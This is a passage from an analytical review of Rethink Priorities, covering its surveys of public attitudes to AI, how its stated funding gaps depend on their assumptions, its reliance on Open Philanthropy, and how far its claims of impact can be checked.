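- 51% would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it.
- 70% thought AI should be regulated in a way similar to how the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% did not.
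- 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.
- 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50.
- 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, against 42% for nuclear war.

In the 2023 poll, many more people supported regulation than feared extinction, so a campaigner who quoted only one of these figures would mislead people. The results are not a reliable guide to opinion now.

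In 2024 RP asked for $75,000 to continue this work. It wanted to study how attitudes had changed, why some people were not concerned about AI safety, and which ways of talking about it worked best. The 2025 edition doesn't say whether anyone funded the proposal, but it reports a series of surveys and expert interviews that Open Philanthropy supported. The post's summary says these were about public attitudes toward AI, while the survey team's section says they were about how the public, workers and heavy users were using LLMs, and with what effects. If the second description is right, they were mostly a different project from the one RP had proposed. A 2025 replication of earlier research on public and expert forecasts of AI risks is closer to the proposal.

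RP's funding requests for 2026 moved toward digital minds. In 2024 RP asked for $60,000 to survey Americans on whether AI systems could be sentient and what rights they should have. A year later Davis and colleagues sought $50,000 to $200,000 for several projects on how different audiences see digital minds and how to talk to those audiences about AI cognition. The repeated request suggests that the first survey did not fully meet the need or did not go ahead.

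Most of the team's work can't be followed through publications. RP counted 31 surveys and analyses in 2024, most of them private commissions, and said that it almost never publishes those. Sometimes the client is happy to release the results, but nobody pays for writing them up. Some commissions also take only hours or days, so the count is a poor measure of how much research RP did. If few AI surveys were published in a given year, readers can't conclude that the team had stopped asking about AI.

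## Judging the funding gaps and the claims of impact

RP has asked for as little as $294,000 and as much as $28.5 million. In 2023 it published two funding-gap figures within about four months, and one was 30 times the other. Both could be right, because the size of a funding gap depends on the assumptions behind it. RP usually states these assumptions, though often in a footnote.

### What to ask of a stated gap

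1. Through what date? In November 2022 Rethink Priorities put its no-growth gap at $5.3 million through the end of that year and $12.7 million through the end of the next. The extra $7.4 million is roughly one more year of spending.
2. With how many months of reserves? The usual number is 12, but in 2022 it was 18. RP published the $5.3 million figure with about six weeks of the year left, so nearly all of that money was for later years.
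3. At what rate of growth? Rethink Priorities (2019) gave a gap of $1.79 million, which is what remained of the larger of two possible budgets after subtracting money already raised. The smaller budget, enough for existing operations and a little more, left a gap of about $745,000.
4. Counting which funders? Some totals cover everyone, and others leave out Open Philanthropy.
5. After subtracting which expected grants? The 2022 gaps ignored income that RP thought likely. They included $1.8 million for global health, although the funder that had paid all of that department's costs was then considering a renewal.

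| Edition | Amount sought | Through | Reserves | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | $294,000 | 2019 | – | – |
| 2019 | $1.79M | 2021 | None stated | Several hires and more paid hours |
| 2020 | $1.57M | 2021 | 12 months | One or two researchers, plus interns |
| 2021 | $5.4M to about $12.9M | 2022 | 12 months | From small planned expansion to the fastest RP thought possible |
| 2022 | $5.3M, $8.3M or $13.0M | 2022 | 18 months | None, 25% in one year, or 125% over two |
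| 2022 | $12.7M, $20.0M or $28.5M | 2023 | 18 months | Same three scenarios |
| July 2023 | $15.1M | 2024 | None stated | Some, rate not stated |
| November 2023 | About $0.5M to $1.4M, excluding Open Philanthropy | 2024 | 12 months | None to 15% |
| November 2025 | $9.3M | 2026 | 12 months | Some, rate not stated |

Reserves can make a request look much larger than a year's budget. In 2021 a reader asked Rethink Priorities (RP) why its most ambitious plan for longtermism needed $5.34 million when the budget for 2022 was $2.5 million. RP replied that the money would cover both 2022 and 2023.

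### Why the gap fell from $15.1 million to $0.5 million

In July 2023, Rethink Priorities listed funding needs of $15.1 million through the end of 2024. That November, it gave a range of about $0.5 million to $1.4 million through the same date.

The biggest difference is that the November range covers only what RP hoped to raise from funders other than Open Philanthropy, while the July total doesn't exclude Open Philanthropy. RP also presented the July figures alongside plans to expand, whereas the bottom of the November range assumes no growth.

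A rough calculation shows how the two figures could be consistent. In November RP expected to spend $11.4 million in 2023 and end the year with assets of $10.3 million. To spend the same amount in 2024 and still end that year with a year's reserves, it would need $22.8 million, or $12.5 million more than those assets. That is not far below the July total, and growth or money raised since July could explain the difference. If RP expected about $12 million from Open Philanthropy and existing pledges, it would need only $0.5 million from elsewhere. Neither post contains this calculation, and some of the assets may have been tied to particular projects, so RP may have reached its figures differently.

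In a separate appeal that November, Rethink Priorities (2023) sought an even smaller sum, $110,000, from people giving less than $100,000 each, and had already raised about $25,000 of it. The same appeal listed possible projects costing about $2.4 million in total. The $2.4 million is room for more funding, and RP could fail to raise most of it without having to shrink.

Wildeford, the main author, called the appeal "a fight for RP to survive the way I want it to". RP expected to have enough money for almost 11 months, so it was not about to close. He described a danger to its independence and its public work. Without more money, RP might do more private work for clients, stop running the EA Survey and pursue fewer of its own ideas.

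### What the $9.3 million for 2026 means

Davis and colleagues wrote that RP had a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 but could "productively use at least $9.3 million". The table of finances in the same post shows that the $9.3 million is new money to be raised, although the wording makes it sound like a larger alternative budget.

RP expected its survey team to spend $355,000 in 2025 and gave the team's room for more funding as $305,000. The post describes the $305,000 as money for new projects, on top of $355,000 for core needs. It is therefore not the team's whole budget for 2026, which would have been a cut from 2025.

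The $2.56 million difference between the $7.5 million budget and RP's $4.94 million in assets is also not a reliable measure of its shortfall. The assets are as of 30 September 2025, with three months of spending still to come that year. They are restricted funds, and the table leaves out several teams. RP wanted to keep at least 12 months' runway in every area as well.

The table's spending figures give a better idea of what the money was for. The last quarter of 2025 would cost about $1.4 million, 2026 without growth $5.75 million, and a year's reserves another $5.75 million. Subtracting the assets from the total leaves about $8 million. On this estimate, most of the $9.3 million would keep the listed teams at their current size and fill their reserves, with about $1.3 million left for growth.

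For animal welfare, the same method comes within $2,000 of RP's $2,185,000, although the post describes using extra money there to hire staff. The method doesn't reproduce the other rows, which RP seems to have built in different ways. RP also had "many pending funding requests" and didn't say whether it had subtracted any. The $9.3 million is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much new money RP could use by the end of 2026, rather than the amount it needed to avoid cuts.

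### The sums sought for AI

In July 2023 Rethink Priorities sought $3.9 million for AI governance and $2.5 million for existential security, together 42% of its total request. In 2025 it sought $525,000 for the new AI Strategy team, enough for four full-time researchers for a year, while half that team would cost $270,000.

The drop is weak evidence of how much RP valued the work, since the 2025 request had no line for IAPS. The $2 million RP sought for Worldview Investigations also included $130,000 to study how law and society should respond if AI systems became conscious.

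The November 2023 appeal had better options for donors who wanted to fund something smaller. In it, Rethink Priorities asked for $114,000 to train one more AI policy researcher and $15,000 to write up what its existential security team had learned from a year of trying to launch new projects.

### Unrestricted money and reliance on Open Philanthropy

RP has long argued that it needs more unrestricted money and more donors. In July 2023, only 25% of its revenue was unrestricted. Its best argument is that large funders tend to wait until an idea has matured, so someone else must pay for early exploration. For example, RP used flexible funds to start studying invertebrate welfare, and Open Philanthropy later gave it a larger grant to expand that work. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* (2025) lists the Moral Weight Project and the early research on digital consciousness as other examples.

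RP also does work, such as the EA Survey, that helps many groups a little but no single funder enough to pay for all of it. Large funders don't always meet a request in full. In 2021 RP wrote that they often covered only 25% to 50% of its needs in an area. When a reader asked what this meant, RP explained that in several cases a grantmaker had given a quarter or half of what an application requested. That is a narrower claim, since other funders might have paid the rest.

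The risk of relying on one funder became clear in 2024, when Good Ventures, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, decided to stop making grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Open Philanthropy had supported most of Rethink Priorities' (RP's) work in those areas over the previous 18 months. RP said that another foundation, The Navigation Fund, had agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but that the work on other invertebrates and wild animals was at severe risk. RP sought $920,000 to keep its nine-person animal welfare team and maintain at least a year's runway.

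In a comment under the post by Davis and colleagues, Hannah Tookey of RP wrote that it expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all from money given for that purpose. Unrestricted gifts had not become the long-term source of funding for this work. RP planned to spend none of its unrestricted funds on invertebrate-specific work that year because it had few of them, needed reserves and had to consider the wishes of some unrestricted donors. A donor who wants to support this work should therefore restrict the gift.

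Restricting a gift doesn't always change what RP does. If someone gives $10,000 for surveys, RP could move $10,000 of its unrestricted money from surveys to something else. In 2023, Kieran Greig said in the comments under the Rethink Priorities summary that this would not happen with gifts for animal welfare or longtermism but could in other areas. He offered to raise an area's budget by the size of the gift if a donor was concerned.

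In 2022 Rethink Priorities warned that depending on a few funders was risky, because losing one could force it to find money quickly and a funder who ignored its research could severely limit its impact. Open Philanthropy's renewed grants are a good sign of impact, since it knows the work well, but they are not an independent test. Staff also have a reason to choose questions that interest their biggest client.

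The posts contain no example of RP changing a finding to please a funder, and Wildeford wrote that RP sometimes disagreed with its funders about what was most valuable. But RP has long wanted a broader funding base. It was already worried in Rethink Priorities (2020) about relying too heavily on EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within the movement, for its work outside animal welfare.

By 2025 RP reported 84 clients, up from about 20 in 2023, and its partners included the Gates Foundation. RP had made progress in finding users for its research, but the post doesn't give Open Philanthropy's share of its income. Open Philanthropy was even helping RP attract other donors by matching up to $400,000 in unrestricted gifts to its global health team.

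### What the surveys and interviews found

The December 2018 plan set a target of having four funders cite Rethink Priorities' (RP's) work. The next year's review did not report whether RP had met it. Instead, it summarized a survey of 47 people, 57% of whom said RP's work had changed their beliefs. The work had influenced seven donations and inspired research in 13 cases, but it had not led any respondent to start a charity or make a hiring decision. RP warned readers not to take the exact results too seriously, because the sample was small and some respondents mattered far more than others.

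In 2020 Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 131 people and got 70 replies, but it did not publish the results. It offered its analysis to funders who wanted to vet it and said it had found interviews particularly helpful. Keeping the answers private may have encouraged people to be frank, but it left ordinary donors with less evidence than they had the year before.

The most informative results come from the 2021 interviews with leaders of organizations that used Rethink Priorities' (RP's) work or that RP hoped would use it. RP had helped about half of them improve at least one important decision, and had failed to be useful in the way it had hoped for about a quarter. It was too early to tell for the rest, and excluding them, the success rate was about two in three. RP did not say how many people it had interviewed, and some interviews were still to come. Even so, few organizations report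 a failure rate like this to their donors.

### How much money did the research influence?

Later claims of impact are often about money. In November 2023 Rethink Priorities reported that its research had "directly informed" more than $10 million in grants that year, an amount at least similar to its own budget. But research can inform a grant without changing it, because a funder can read a report and then make the same grant it would have made anyway.

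RP spent about $11.4 million that year, which donors could have put into similar grants. To do as much good on this measure alone, RP's research would have had to roughly double the value of the $10 million or so in grants that it informed, even if it improved every one of them. RP believed that it also influenced people in ways the total didn't capture, and research can affect grants for years. Those harder-to-measure effects therefore matter a great deal to the case for funding RP.

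The totals are also imprecise. Rethink Priorities' *5 years of RP* (2023) puts the funding RP had influenced over five years at "tens of millions of dollars" in the text and "$10M+" in a graphic. Both can be true, but they give very different impressions. The 2025 edition mentions support for decision-makers with budgets involving hundreds of millions of dollars, but that figure doesn't measure RP's effect on those budgets.

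RP's work on animal welfare in the European Union shows how hard claims of impact are to check. In 2021 RP reported that it had moved "several million dollars" to what it believed were better approaches. A reader asked for exact numbers, the organizations involved and the approaches the money had moved between. RP replied that it could not share the total or who was involved, but was confident that it had unlocked millions for something that would not otherwise have happened. It added that perhaps half of the money would not have been spent at all, and a smaller part would have gone to less promising work.

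That reply is useful because it at least estimates what would have happened without RP, but no outsider can test the estimate. In July 2023 RP wrote that its talks with dozens of European groups had shaped how those groups allocated "over $1M" of their budgets. This sum may differ from the 2021 one or cover less, but readers can't tell.

Some smaller claims are easier to verify because an outsider could ask the people involved, though Rethink Priorities (RP) chose which successes to publish. In 2022 RP reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended that the charity evaluator GiveWell add weather forecasting to a study, and was willing to pay for the addition. In 2025 the director of the charity Family Empowerment Media said on the record that RP's review had directly affected one of the charity's decisions.

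### Admitted mistakes and the promised evaluation

In July 2023 Rethink Priorities said its biggest early mistake was failing to plan how each project would influence anyone and to put enough resources into measuring whether it did. It said it had relied too much on producing research and hoping that it would have an impact "just by existing".

RP also admitted that taking on PriorityWiki in 2018 was a mistake, because it was not well placed to coordinate the many volunteers the project would have needed. It said it had spent too long on several pieces of research that would have had more impact if released earlier, and it wished it had set up stronger project management before its rapid growth in 2022.

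RP has been slower to fix its public reporting of impact. In 2020 it hoped to devote more resources to evaluating itself in 2021. In 2022 it wanted to estimate the return on its projects and publish the results. In 2023 it said it tracked its impact internally but had not had time to share as much as it intended.

In November 2025 Davis and colleagues made a firmer commitment, saying that RP was developing an evaluation system to track the later effects of its work and planned to present the results in 2026. RP also promised to publish its methods and discuss null results candidly. Searches in early December 2026 found no such evaluation, but they could easily have missed a recent one.
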